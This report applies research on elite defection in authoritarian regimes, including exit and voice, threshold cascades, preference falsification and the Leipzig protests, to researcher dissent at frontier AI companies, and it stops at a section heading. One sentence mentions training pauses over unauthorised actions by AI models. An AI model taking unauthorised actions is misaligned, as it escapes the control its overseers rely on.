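# Insider Defection at AI Companies: What Research on Regime Elites Predicts and What the Record Shows

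## What insider defection is, and how far an AI company resembles a regime

Insider defection is an open break with an organisation's leadership by someone influential inside it. Political scientists have studied it mostly in authoritarian regimes, where rulers depend on generals, ministers and party officials who could turn against them. The best-known claim in this literature comes from Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, who compared the ends of dictatorships in southern Europe and Latin America. In 1986 they wrote that every transition from authoritarian rule begins, directly or indirectly, with "important divisions within the authoritarian regime itself". These divisions are between hard-liners, who want to keep the regime as it is, and soft-liners, who come to think it must open up. The two groups differ little at first. In a passage that Biekart (2015) quotes, O'Donnell and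 Schmitter say that soft-liners helped to set up the regime, usually hold important posts in it, and may once have been as willing as hard-liners to use repression.

People now ask whether something similar could happen at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Within a month, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described a revolt led by elite researchers. The newsletter edition of that report, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), adds the judgement that any deal the companies strike with the US government, or with one another, will also have to satisfy their top scientists. If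 so, those scientists hold something close to a veto, and it matters what would make them use it.

Even among regimes, the famous 1986 claim has limited support. Geddes (2004), in *Authoritarian Breakdown*, counted more than 125 authoritarian regimes that had ended since the Second World War and found that the claim fits mainly one type, military rule. Most transitions after the Soviet collapse did not start with a split inside the old regime, and most African ones started from below. Geddes explains the difference by what insiders want. Professional officers care most about the survival and unity of the armed forces, and they can return to the barracks if governing threatens either. Party officials and a dictator's personal circle have no such fallback, so they tend to hold on to power together despite their quarrels. AI researchers look more like the officers in this respect, since their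 profession does not depend on any one company staying in the lead.

Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, accepted that a regime must split before it opens up, but warned against looking only at what happens inside the regime. Insiders often act on how they expect the opposition to react. They may also disagree over issues unrelated to democracy, such as trade policy, and so give the opposition room to mobilise. A later University of Oslo project on 28 electoral autocracies assumes that elite divisions can produce political change, but still treats it as an open question which divisions do so and whether the change is democratic.

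### Insiders and their options

In this report, an insider is someone whose position gives them influence over an organisation, inside information about it, or control of something it needs. Directors and executives qualify through influence, and a mid-level engineer who has seen unpublished safety tests qualifies through information. Investors and a small number of researchers qualify because the company would struggle without their money or skills. Brookings' *Researchers united* repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The figure is only a guess and the number has grown since, but scarce expertise explains why a scientist with no board seat can still worry a chief executive.

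Defection is an insider's open break with the leadership, whether by leaving, opposing it publicly or refusing to cooperate. The business press uses the word more loosely. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) applies it to employees of Thinking Machines Lab who left for OpenAI, where several had worked before. Such a job change may seriously harm a company, but it need not involve any disagreement over what the company is doing.

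The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member who thinks an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes a member slow to leave. Someone reluctant to leave has more reason to object, and managers have more reason to listen if they think that person might still leave.

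Exit and voice can interfere with each other. Hirschman began with the puzzle of why the Nigerian railway kept performing badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch to trucks, and they would also have complained loudest had they stayed. Public money covered the railway's losses, so the lost revenue alarmed nobody and the managers kept their jobs.

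An AI company could go the same way if its most worried researchers leave first, because the average opinion among those who remain would shift toward the leadership's. The part about money applies less well, because no treasury can replace a lost scientist, and a company that competes for very few people is hurt by each departure. Hirschman also came to think that the two responses could strengthen each other. His 1993 article on the fall of East Germany describes how citizens' flight to the West in 1989 helped bring out protesters who intended to stay.

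Hirschman also argued that people can never fully exit an organisation whose output reaches everyone, members or not. A parent can move a child to a private school but still has to live in a town where the public schools educated most people. Hirschman thought this gave people a reason to leave noisily and keep fighting from outside. The argument applies directly to people who fear what AI companies are building. A researcher who leaves because another company has more computing power can put the old employer out of mind, but one who leaves for fear of a catastrophe cannot, because quitting does not reduce their own exposure to it.

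### Kinds of defection

The acts that people group under defection mix exit and voice in different proportions:

- Moving quietly to a rival is exit with almost no voice. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, one of several moves that Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists. Such a move counts as defection only if the person also breaks openly with the old leadership.
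- Founding a rival is exit that creates a new competitor. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, did this with Thinking Machines Lab. Whether a founder is also making a protest depends on the reasons they give, and founders have commercial motives for giving flattering ones.
- Public resignation joins exit to voice. The person leaves and states an objection to the organisation as the reason, as Coxon did.
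- A letter by current staff is voice without exit, and the number of names gives each signatory some protection. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed one in July 2026 that asked for tools to slow automated AI development.
- Disclosure to authorities carries voice outside the organisation. It may be confidential, in which case the break is open only to the regulator who receives it.
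- Refusal to work means staying in the post and declining a particular task. *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, drew a debate over whether employees should refuse work that makes models more capable and let the company dismiss them. One objection in the replies was that a company would hold off until it could fire the person over something that made the employee look bad.
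- Withdrawal of money is exit by an investor, who sells or declines to join the next round. It hurts most when the company needs new capital soon.

Adam Fefer, who wrote a 2025 guide for pro-democracy organisers, classifies defection differently. He separates "breaking", which means leaving visibly, from "binding", which means staying to change the institution from within, and he divides each into speaking, acting and standing in the way. *What the pro-democracy movement knows about quitting*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies his scheme to AI companies. Binding includes cases that a list of dramatic exits misses, such as a person who keeps a senior post so that a more compliant colleague cannot have it. Outsiders may never hear of such a case.

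Insiders also often voice objections without defecting. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to reconstruct a dispute that staff won inside the company. Counting only open breaks therefore understates insiders' influence, probably most where leaders give way early.

### Matching the parts

Svolik (2012) argues that every dictator faces two conflicts, one with the population he rules and one with the elites he rules alongside. The comparison with a company rests on the second conflict. The table lists the nearest equivalents.

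| Part | Authoritarian regime | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Dictator, junta or party head | Chief executive, often a founder |
| Ruling coalition | Senior officers, ministers, party officials | Directors, executives, leading researchers, large investors |
| Rewards of staying | Office, income, protection | Pay, equity, computing resources, a say in what the company builds |
| Sanctions | Demotion, exile, prison, death | Dismissal, loss of equity, lawsuits |
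| Opposition | Rival parties, protest movements | Campaign groups, outside scientists, former staff |
| Outside powers | Foreign governments, lenders | Governments, courts, rival companies, suppliers of chips |

The last row fits worst because a dictator answers to no higher authority at home, whereas a company operates under a state that can tax it, sue it or order it to stop. *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, a Wilson Center working paper, places the first critical threshold of a transition at the point when some group in the ruling bloc seeks support from forces outside it. For a regime insider, that usually means courting an opposition with little formal power. An AI researcher can go to a legislator or regulator who may be able to bind the company by law, so appeals to outsiders should matter more at AI companies than in regimes.

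### Where the comparison fails

A researcher who leaves OpenAI breaks no law and may well get a raise, while an officer who abandons a junta may have nowhere safe to go. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the frontier companies as a single, closely connected ecosystem in which top researchers keep moving despite enormous pay and prestigious titles. We should therefore expect far more exits than in a regime, and observers should learn less from each one. People infer that a general who flees had a strong reason, but a researcher may change employers to get more chips. A count of departures is poor evidence of discontent, so the cases worth studying are those in which the leaver gave something up, such as unvested equity (promised shares that an employee loses by leaving too early).

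The effect on voice is harder to predict. Easy exit may cause a company to lose its critics, as the Nigerian railway did, but it also gives people who object before leaving more leverage, because their threat to leave is believable. Lovely's account of a president backing down fits the second possibility better, though one episode cannot show which effect is usually larger.

Penalties differ even more sharply. In the coup plots that Geddes models, officers who join a failed attempt risk court martial and execution, and officers who stay loyal to a government that falls risk exile, prison or death, so each officer watches the others and tries to side with the majority. At a company, a failed rebel loses a job and perhaps some equity, and colleagues who stayed out of the dispute usually lose very little. Companies should therefore have more lone dissenters, who act earlier, and fewer sudden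 shifts by the whole group. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened within days to leave too, which does not fit this prediction well.

A commenter on *What the pro-democracy movement knows about quitting* doubted the whole comparison because speaking out is much easier without the threat of violence or jail. The post's author replied that the data came from elected governments that were eroding their own institutions, where most defectors faced losing their careers or friends, not prison. Protest also made up 57% of the 293 tactics in the data, which the author thought unlikely if protest were very dangerous. That figure is weak evidence, because a list of what people did cannot show how many others kept quiet out of fear. The point about elected governments is a good one. It suggests that backsliding democracies are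 a better guide to AI companies than police states are, and that findings about the fear of violence should carry over least.

Unlike a regime, an AI company has rivals doing the same work. A regime alone governs its territory, so if its army stops obeying, no rival government continues the repression. If half of one AI company's researchers walked out, competitors would continue the work and might hire them to do it. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would behave as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. This belief gives worried insiders a moral reason to stay that few members of a junta could credibly claim. Competition also limits what a defection can achieve, because a victory inside one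 company may only change which company builds a system. Insiders who see this should direct their demands at the whole industry, and some do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has favoured binding rules that would hold every AI company to a more measured pace.

Most AI insiders who break ranks want their company to behave differently and do not much mind who runs it. Coxon urged researchers to call for "different conditions" and did not ask for anyone's removal. Companies resemble regimes more than they seem to in this respect, because regime elites can also want reform without a change of power. Mainwaring distinguishes liberalisation, which eases repression within the existing regime, from democratisation, which replaces the regime. He notes that the elites who began liberalising mostly expected to stay in power. They often failed to, because a limited opening showed everyone else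 that change was possible.

A company's leaders can agree to change its conduct and keep their jobs, so they should make concessions more readily than a dictator who fears that any concession will end his rule. Their concessions should also be easier to reverse. Nolan reports that, partly in response to the July letter, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training in mid-2026 while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

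## What makes a regime insider stay or leave

Members of a ruling party get state resources, illicit income and a career, and they risk losing all of it if they leave. Opposition parties can seldom offer as much. In *Strategic Uncertainty and Elite Defections in Electoral Autocracies*, del Río (2022) asks why anyone defects on these terms. Electoral autocracies are dictatorships that hold multiparty elections. Much of the recent research concerns them, partly because politicians there can publicly change sides and run again under another label.

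### The decision as an inequality

Most explanations compare what an insider gains by staying with what they gain by leaving. In the simplest version, R is the reward of staying, p is the chance of actually receiving it, O is the outside option (the best position the insider could have after leaving) and C is the penalty for going. The insider leaves when

p × R < O − C

Suppose a deputy minister hopes for a governorship worth 100 to her. She could make 60 in private business, but a vindictive tax inspection would cost her 10. Leaving is worth 50, so she leaves once her chance of the governorship falls below one half. If the penalty were 40, she would stay until the chance fell below one fifth. If the penalty were still 10 but business offered her 90, she would leave once the chance fell below four fifths.

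A ruler who wants to keep her can raise the reward, punish people who leave, worsen her prospects elsewhere, or make his promise more believable. If she thinks she has a 45% chance of getting the reward, he could keep her by raising it to 112 or by convincing her that the chance is 51%. The second option doesn't require a larger reward, but he would have to give up the freedom to break his word.

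The inequality assumes that an insider who stays and gets no reward ends up with nothing, but the officers in Geddes' coup plots could go to prison for staying loyal to a government that fell. If going unrewarded would leave the deputy minister with −20 instead of 0, she leaves once her chance of a reward drops below 58%. The inequality also treats the outside option as fixed, but an opposition party is more attractive when other insiders are joining it too. One person's decision therefore depends on everyone else's, and thresholds are a way to describe that dependence.

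### Evidence from ruling parties

The most detailed test comes from Russia. In *Elite Defection under Autocracy*, Reuter and Szakonyi (2019) studied candidates of United Russia, the ruling party, who ran for regional legislatures and then ran again in the same region within six years. A candidate who ran the second time as an independent or for another party counted as a defector.

According to their appendix, Reuter and Szakonyi began with 117,834 candidacies between 1999 and 2016, of which 19,131 were for United Russia. Only 4,313 of those were followed by a second run. A research assistant searched news reports on the suspected defectors, and the researchers dropped 21 cases in which the party seemed to have expelled the person. The final sample had 4,291 cases, of which 320, or 7.5%, were defections.

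Directors of private firms and people who had once won a seat as independents defected more often than other candidates. Both groups had better outside options because they could continue in politics without the party's help. Candidates defected less often if they had won their first election, stood high on the party's list, or worked for the government or a party. They had good reason to expect rewards for staying loyal.

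The type of ballot also mattered. Candidates who ran in a single-member district defected about 12% of the time, against 2.5% for other candidates, even after adjusting for past electoral success. A district candidate has to win over voters directly, and some of those voters will follow the candidate out of the party. The size of the gap is uncertain. An alternative statistical model in the appendix also finds that district candidates defected more often, but by only one or two percentage points.

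Defections were also more common in regions where firms with ties to the party profited less from those ties, and where United Russia gave more of the leadership posts to the opposition. Rulers hand out such posts to pacify their opponents, but this leaves fewer for loyalists. Reuter and Szakonyi conclude that many of the steps autocrats take against outside threats make insiders more likely to defect.

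The study's main sample leaves out 14,818 of the 19,131 United Russia candidacies because they never led to a second run. Some of those candidates retired and others sought a different office. The group also includes any who left in disgust and never stood again. The researchers traced these careers separately as far as they could, but their main results describe politicians who broke with the party and kept competing. The comparison is also observational, and people who run companies may be more ambitious or more willing to take risks, either of which could lead them to defect.

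Economic conditions also matter across countries. In *Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties* (2011), Ora John Reuter and Jennifer Gandhi studied 227 elections for chief executive between 1946 and 2004, all in regimes where one party dominated but others could compete. Defections from the ruling party became more likely as incomes fell. Reuter and Gandhi argue that a bad economy gives an ambitious insider something to campaign on.

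Falling incomes could also make staying less valuable, because a poorer government has less to hand out and its promises look less safe. A correlation between income and defection cannot separate the two explanations. The data are also on elections rather than individuals, so they cannot show which insiders left. Del Río also criticizes earlier research for mostly recording whether a high-level defection happened, which gives one departure the same weight as a mass walkout, even though rulers worry far more about the walkout.

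In his own study, he followed the individual careers of 15,013 legislators and ministers in 12 electoral autocracies and recorded who went over to the opposition. Defections rose during economic downturns, which agrees with Reuter and Gandhi. They also rose where the ruling party had weak internal mechanisms and depended on many factions, and when the government's control of the mass media weakened.

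del Río explains these results by what he calls strategic uncertainty. A discontented minister does not know how many colleagues feel the same way, nor how voters would receive her if she left. Autocracies are opaque, and rulers work hard to look as if everyone supports them. Weaker control of the media helps her to find sympathetic voters and helps them to find her. On this account, an insider can be unhappy for years and then leave quickly, with no change in her grievances, because she has learned something about other people.

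An earlier thesis by the same researcher, *Should I stay, or should I go?* (del Río Rodríguez, 2020), uses nearly the same data but explains the media's role differently. In that account, politicians defect when they do not expect the media to harass them, so a free press matters because it lowers the penalty for defecting. Both explanations may be right. The thesis also found that defections cluster towards the end of a legislative term, when politicians have less of their current job left to lose and the next election is close. Shares that vest on a fixed date could produce similar clusters of departures at AI companies.

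Twelve countries is a small number for testing claims about party strength, no matter how many politicians the data include from each. Career records now cover 35,562 politicians in 28 electoral autocracies, which should allow a better test.

### Why predictable rewards hold a coalition together

Svolik treats the relationship between a dictator and his allies as a problem of sharing power when nobody can enforce the bargain. The dictator needs allies, so he promises them a share of offices and income, but once he is secure, he gains by taking back a little of it. The allies' one real sanction is to threaten to remove him, and carrying out that threat is dangerous. They also often cannot tell whether he is cheating, because a minister's dismissal may be a fair response to incompetence or the start of a purge.

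Formal institutions help with this. If a ruling committee meets regularly, promotions follow a known sequence and leaders serve fixed terms, the allies can see a breach when it happens. An official who has watched loyal colleagues rise on schedule can put up with a poor post for several years. In the inequality, institutions raise p without raising R. They also protect the dictator, because allies who can check what he is doing have less reason to move against him first out of suspicion.

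The Russian results fit this account, though the measurement is weak. Reuter and Szakonyi found more defections in regions where formal institutions were lacking and personal ties to the governor mattered more. Their two indicators were an expert survey about appointments and whether the region's chief executive belonged to an ethnic minority, which is a very indirect sign of personal rule. The two correlate at only 0.23 across regions, so they can hardly both be good measures of the same thing. The results also agree with del Río's finding on weak parties in a different set of countries, and that agreement supports the account better than either indicator does alone.

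Institutions also need people to defend them, because a rule makes a breach visible but somebody still has to object. In 2012, Svolik cited China as a country where leadership changes had become regular and institutionalised. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi Jinping took a third term as party leader in 2022.

Companies have an advantage here because courts enforce employment contracts, but courts will not usually enforce an informal assurance that a research team will get computing power or a say over what the company releases. The theory therefore applies best to promises of influence, which may be what a worried researcher cares about most.

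### Why each insider waits for someone else

If a leader is breaking his bargain with all his allies, they would all gain from stopping him, but whoever confronts him faces the consequences alone. Each ally therefore hopes another will do it, which economists call free-riding.

A standard piece of game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, shows why numbers can make this worse. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced it in 1985. Suppose that any one insider could stop the leader, that success is worth 100 to every insider, and that the person who acts pays 20. They cannot agree beforehand on who will do it. In equilibrium, each must be indifferent between acting and waiting, so the chance that nobody else acts has to be 20/100. If q is the chance that any one insider keeps quiet and there are n insiders, then

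q^(n − 1) = 0.2

With two insiders, each keeps quiet with probability q = 0.2, so the chance that both do is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With ten insiders, q rises to about 0.84, and the chance that all ten keep quiet is about 17%. That makes it about four times as likely that nobody stops the leader, even though any one of the ten could.

Real resistance usually takes more than one person, which makes it harder still. But the record of coups fits the basic idea. In autocracies since 1946, military officers have been less likely to try to replace the leader where the ruling party was strong, and party officials have been less likely to try where the military was strong. Each group seems to leave the job to the other when it can. Consistent with this, party officials have been somewhat more likely to act where the army relied on armoured vehicles, which are slow and conspicuous and so make a military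 coup harder to stage. A one-standard-deviation increase in mechanisation was associated with a 12% rise in the likelihood of a party-led coup.

Distrust could produce much of the same pattern. An officer may hold back because he thinks the party would side with the leader against him, rather than because he expects the party to act first. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argued that a lack of cohesion can deprive regime members of their influence over a dictator even when he shares power widely.

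This can be reconciled with del Río's finding that regimes with many factions suffer more defections if we distinguish exit from voice. Quarrels between factions make exit more likely because a politician can leave alone and gain personally from leaving. They also weaken voice, since restraining a leader takes several people who trust one another. A divided coalition may therefore lose many members and still fail to restrain its leader. The same could happen at an AI company where many researchers share a worry, each assumes that a more senior colleague will raise it, and those who lose patience leave separately.

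### Public opinion

In Burkina Faso, opinion outside the regime seems to have influenced people inside it. President Blaise Compaoré had ruled for 27 years and had repeatedly got around term limits when protests forced him out in October 2014. The ruling party had begun to break up that January, when several leading figures, including former prime minister Roch Marc Christian Kaboré, resigned and founded their own party. Kaboré won the presidency in 2015.

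Interviews with politicians who left the party, along with the 2008 and 2012 rounds of the Afrobarometer public opinion survey, suggest that growing popular support for democracy made leaving more rewarding and less dangerous. Voters who object to a president staying on indefinitely will reward a politician who breaks with him, and they make it riskier for the regime to punish that politician. This applies even to insiders who don't share the public's beliefs, as long as they notice them.

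The evidence for that chain is suggestive at best. It comes from a single country, and two survey rounds can show what citizens thought but not whether elites were responding to it. Politicians who abandoned a ruler who then fell also have a reason to say they were following the people. Del Rio's more recent *Under pressure?* similarly argues that insiders defect when they see a chance to turn mass protests into votes for themselves.

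AI researchers do not need votes, so public opinion should affect them less directly. It could still affect how willing other employers, donors and legislators are to welcome someone who has broken with a company. It could also make a company look worse for suing a former employee.

### Two predictions

**Insiders with their own following, money or contacts defect first.** In Russia these were business owners and politicians who had won seats without the party. At an AI company they would be scientists with a public reputation, founders and early employees who are already rich, and people whom investors would back in a new venture. A junior employee may be far more alarmed but have nowhere comparable to go, so the order in which people leave is a poor guide to who is most worried. Leaders also know who can leave most easily and may offer those people the most to stay, which would delay some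 of the departures that the theory expects earliest.

**Defections rise when future rewards become uncertain.** A small, reliable reward can hold people better than a large one they have started to doubt. At a company, we should expect departures to follow events that cast doubt on earlier promises, such as a change of leadership, a reorganisation or a cut in the resources promised to a team. Conditions that have been bad for years but haven't worsened should lead to fewer departures. A fall in the company's value should also weaken loyalty, as a recession does for a ruling party, though an industry-wide slump would also reduce the number of jobs elsewhere.

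Both predictions come from research on career politicians, whose principles are hard to observe. Suppose the deputy minister from the earlier example finds the regime distasteful, which makes staying worth 20 less to her. She will then leave once her chance of the governorship falls below 70%. A colleague with no scruples and a business offer worth 80 instead of 60 would leave at the same point. A researcher who sees only when each of them left cannot tell their motives apart, and is likely to attribute the departures to business connections because those are easier to record than scruples.

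Some scholars have begun to look beyond what insiders stand to gain or lose. Song, in *Trends in Political Science Research*, reviewed work published between 2018 and 2025 and noted newer approaches that stress contingency, routine and non-rational decisions. A politician who gives up a secure reward on principle may well leave politics altogether. Reuter and Szakonyi would have missed anyone who did so, because they could count politicians as defectors only if they ran for office again.

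## How one defection leads to others

Some insiders who would never break with the leadership alone would do it if others did too. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of the group who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Joining a riot gets safer as the riot grows, since the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Strikes are similar, so Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

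His main example has 100 people in a square, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 riots unprompted and breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, someone still breaks the window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there.

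The average threshold in the two crowds differs by a hundredth of a point, but newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second. Two groups with nearly the same opinions can behave in opposite ways, so behaviour is a poor guide to opinion. If a researcher resigns in protest and nobody follows, we learn little about whether colleagues agree.

Granovetter's result also holds when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, rather than one artificial list. When thresholds are close to the average, at most about six of the 100 people riot, but once the standard deviation passes about 12.2, nearly all of them do. A group with more varied thresholds can produce a larger riot than a uniform one because more of its members are willing to act early.

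Friendships also affect whether people join. Suppose someone will join only once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people have joined. If she gives friends twice the weight of strangers, and 15 of her 20 friends have joined, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so she joins. Defection at a company should therefore spread more easily within a close research team than between departments.

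### Why discontent stays hidden

People cannot respond to colleagues' views that they never see. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this problem. According to *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), people weigh reputation against integrity when they decide what to say in public. Reputation covers the rewards and punishments for taking a side, and each side can reward its supporters better as it grows. Integrity covers the discomfort of saying something they do not believe. When reputation matters more to them, people publicly support a government they dislike, which Kuran calls preference falsification.

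In one of his numerical cases, nobody openly opposes the government, and this is stable because each person sees no opposition to join. If people came to expect that more than 20% would side with the opposition, the most hostile would declare themselves, their declarations would bring out the slightly less hostile, and eventually everyone would be in opposition. In another case, nobody speaks out even though a fifth of the population wants the opposition's programme in full. Private discontent can make a collapse possible, but starting one takes a change in what people expect of each other or in the rewards and penalties for taking sides.

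This would explain why well-informed people miss revolutions. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran extended the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He wrote that people there had hidden their dislike of communist rule so well that they misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. When pollsters asked East Germans in early 1990 whether they had expected the revolution, about three quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

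After a revolution, grievances come into the open and the outcome looks inevitable. Former loyalists also have a reason to claim they always opposed the regime. People's ability to hide their views makes Kuran's theory plausible but also hard to test, because a calm country could be either contented or full of people concealing their opposition. Outsiders likewise can't easily tell whether employees at a calm AI company are contented or hiding their views.

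### What the Leipzig crowds revealed

The best-documented case is Leipzig, where East Germans demonstrated on Mondays in 1989. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* puts the gathering on September 4 at around 1,200 people. The usual estimate for October 9 is about 70,000. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) reports that the protests ran for thirteen consecutive Mondays from September 25 and peaked at more than 300,000 people on November 6. The Berlin Wall opened three days later. Before that autumn, there had been no mass demonstrations in East Germany since 1953, when the state violently put down a revolt by 500,000 people.

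An earlier article, Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), analysed 42 Monday demonstrations over five cycles between 1989 and 1991. In her account, each citizen knew a little about how bad the regime was, and turnout made some of that information public. A protest's effect depends on how far turnout is above or below what people expected, so a small protest can change many minds, and a movement can collapse soon after a huge one. The public discounts the participation of extremists, who would march under almost any government, so a movement also needs people with moderate views to turn out.

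Some invented numbers show why. Suppose employees think there is a 20% chance that their leadership is hiding a serious safety problem. A colleague who would resign whether or not there was a problem tells them nothing by resigning. A moderate colleague might resign with a probability of 60% if there were a problem and 10% if there were not. If she goes, their estimate triples:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

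If she stays, it falls to 10%. Silence from people everyone expects to object is therefore evidence in the leadership's favour, even if only fear keeps them quiet.

The same arithmetic explains why observers learn more from an act that requires sacrifice than from one that doesn't. Suppose that, instead of resigning, the moderate could tick a box in an anonymous survey, and had a 90% chance of doing so if there were a problem and a 60% chance if there were not. Her tick would raise the estimate only to 27%. An act is a costly signal when someone who did not mean it would lose too much by doing it.

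### Agreement, news and safety

A defection can bring out others in three ways, which observers often run together.

A defection may show people that others agree with them. Kuran emphasises this effect, which requires no new facts about the organisation. It influences only those who were already unhappy, and a trustworthy published poll could produce it too.

A defection may also reveal information about the organisation, as in Lohmann's account. That information can turn previously content people against the organisation, including outsiders. How persuasive it is depends on what the defector was in a position to know, so a resignation by someone who ran safety tests should count for more than one by an equally worried colleague in sales.

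A defection may also lower the penalty that others expect, depending on what happens to the people who have already acted. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, by Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, stresses that no group organised the Leipzig gathering of October 9 and that the authorities did not try to crack down on it. Anyone deciding whether to march the next Monday knew that 70,000 people had done so and gone home. Dale's *Who were 'the people'?* quotes a protester who remembered walking into the crowd alone, seeing police and feeling no fear.

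All three effects probably played a part in Leipzig, but turnout figures alone cannot show how much each contributed. Penalties are milder at an AI company, so agreement and news should matter more there.

Employees can agree in private and still do nothing, because agreement has to be public to have its full effect. Suppose three researchers are each willing to refuse a task if the other two also refuse. Each receives a private note saying that all three are willing, but doesn't know that the others received it too. For all the first researcher knows, the second still thinks she is the only one willing and will do the task. If someone reads the note aloud with all three in the room, nobody learns anything new about the others' opinions, but each can now count on the others to refuse. Their willingness has become common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it, knows that the others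 know, and so on.

Expectations can matter even when everyone understands the situation perfectly. In a small model by Lohmann, ten people can overturn a regime if at least three of them revolt. Each values success at 1 and has a private cost of taking part between 0 and 1. The model has three equilibria. In the first, nobody revolts. In the second, each person revolts with a probability of about 4%, and the chance of success is less than half a percent. In the third, each revolts with a probability of about 28%, and the chance of success is about 57%. The people, costs and benefits are the same in all three, so the difference comes only from what people expect each other to do.

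### Why chains often fail to start

A person's threshold is hard to observe before they act. Researchers can infer it from the order in which people joined, but Granovetter acknowledged that this is circular and explains little by itself. He described an attempt by David Dozier to improve on it by using data from 18 Korean villages to predict how family planning would spread in five others. The threshold method beat standard methods only when background characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in women's thresholds, and some of those characteristics may have been measured too late to count as causes. Nobody has comparable data on the staff of AI companies.

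Asking participants afterwards has its own problems. Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed taking part would make a difference. Opp concluded that protesters had overestimated their chances, which would help explain why they did not leave the risk to others. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew they had won and might have answered differently after a defeat. Opp replied that Lohmann's model lacked empirical input. Both criticisms seem fair. A writer who stood in the crowds of 1989 still calls their behaviour "mysterious" in an essay in The New York Review of Books.

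Most first acts of defiance also fail to spread. Granovetter imagined a city with thresholds distributed evenly from 0 to 99% and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. About 37% of those crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody willing to follow a single person. Just over half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's distribution exactly. Histories of successful revolutions and lists of famous resignations leave out the cases that didn't spread.

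Punishing the first people to act can also break a chain, because it raises the expected penalty and removes the people others were waiting to follow. No mass protest occurred for 36 years after the 1953 revolt was crushed, which suggests that the effect can last. But punishment can backfire if moderates learn something new about the leadership from it, so its effect at a company is hard to predict. The effect of loyalists' behaviour is equally uncertain. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* notes that a large turnout by the opposing side might either discourage activists or spur them on, depending on the theory.

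Once a chain of defections has begun, people who do not agree with it can still join in. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing was right but could not say so without losing status. This kind of social pressure works only when others can see what a person does. Saxonberg (1999), in *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models*, points out that Czechoslovaks demonstrated after working hours and rarely marched from their workplaces together, so nobody could check who had stayed at home. Colleagues can easily check who has signed a staff letter, so the number of OpenAI employees who signed the November 2023 letter, which was most of them, may overstate how many privately wanted what it demanded.

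### Defection inside the East German elite

Crowds are an imperfect guide to insiders, who are few, know one another and have more to lose. In *They Divided the Sky*, Gomza and Tereshchenko (2019) studied the 214 members of the ruling party's Central Committee during the same autumn. They searched three state newspapers from October 1 to November 17 for members who publicly supported the demonstrators, called for civil rights or wanted a smaller role for the party. They found 54, about a quarter of the committee.

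Gomza and Tereshchenko expected the cascade to speed up as it went, but the number of members holding to the old line fell at a roughly constant rate. They suggest that strong ruling parties may slow such cascades, or that state newspapers hid the acceleration.

But a constant rate does not rule out a chain, because in Granovetter's square exactly one more person joins at each step. The timing is more informative, since declarations peaked at up to nine a day around two Central Committee meetings. At the October meeting the committee replaced the party leader, Erich Honecker, with Egon Krenz, and at the November meeting the entire Politburo resigned. Members seem to have waited for a public event that made it safer to speak. Some may not have been defecting at all, since Krenz had proclaimed a change of course and they could support liberalisation by following their new leader.

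Support for liberalisation was most strongly associated with responsibility for violence. Of the 24 members whose offices could require them to decide whether to use force against protesters, 15 came out for liberalisation, compared with 39 of the other 190. Among those 190, the inner circle was no more loyal than the rest, despite its greater privileges. Officials who might have to order a crackdown had reason to fear prosecution if the opposition won, and may also have recoiled from bloodshed. The study's data cannot show which motive mattered more, and the pattern may simply reflect newspapers quoting these officials more often. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be someone who has to approve a release they consider dangerous.

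### Which defections should spread furthest

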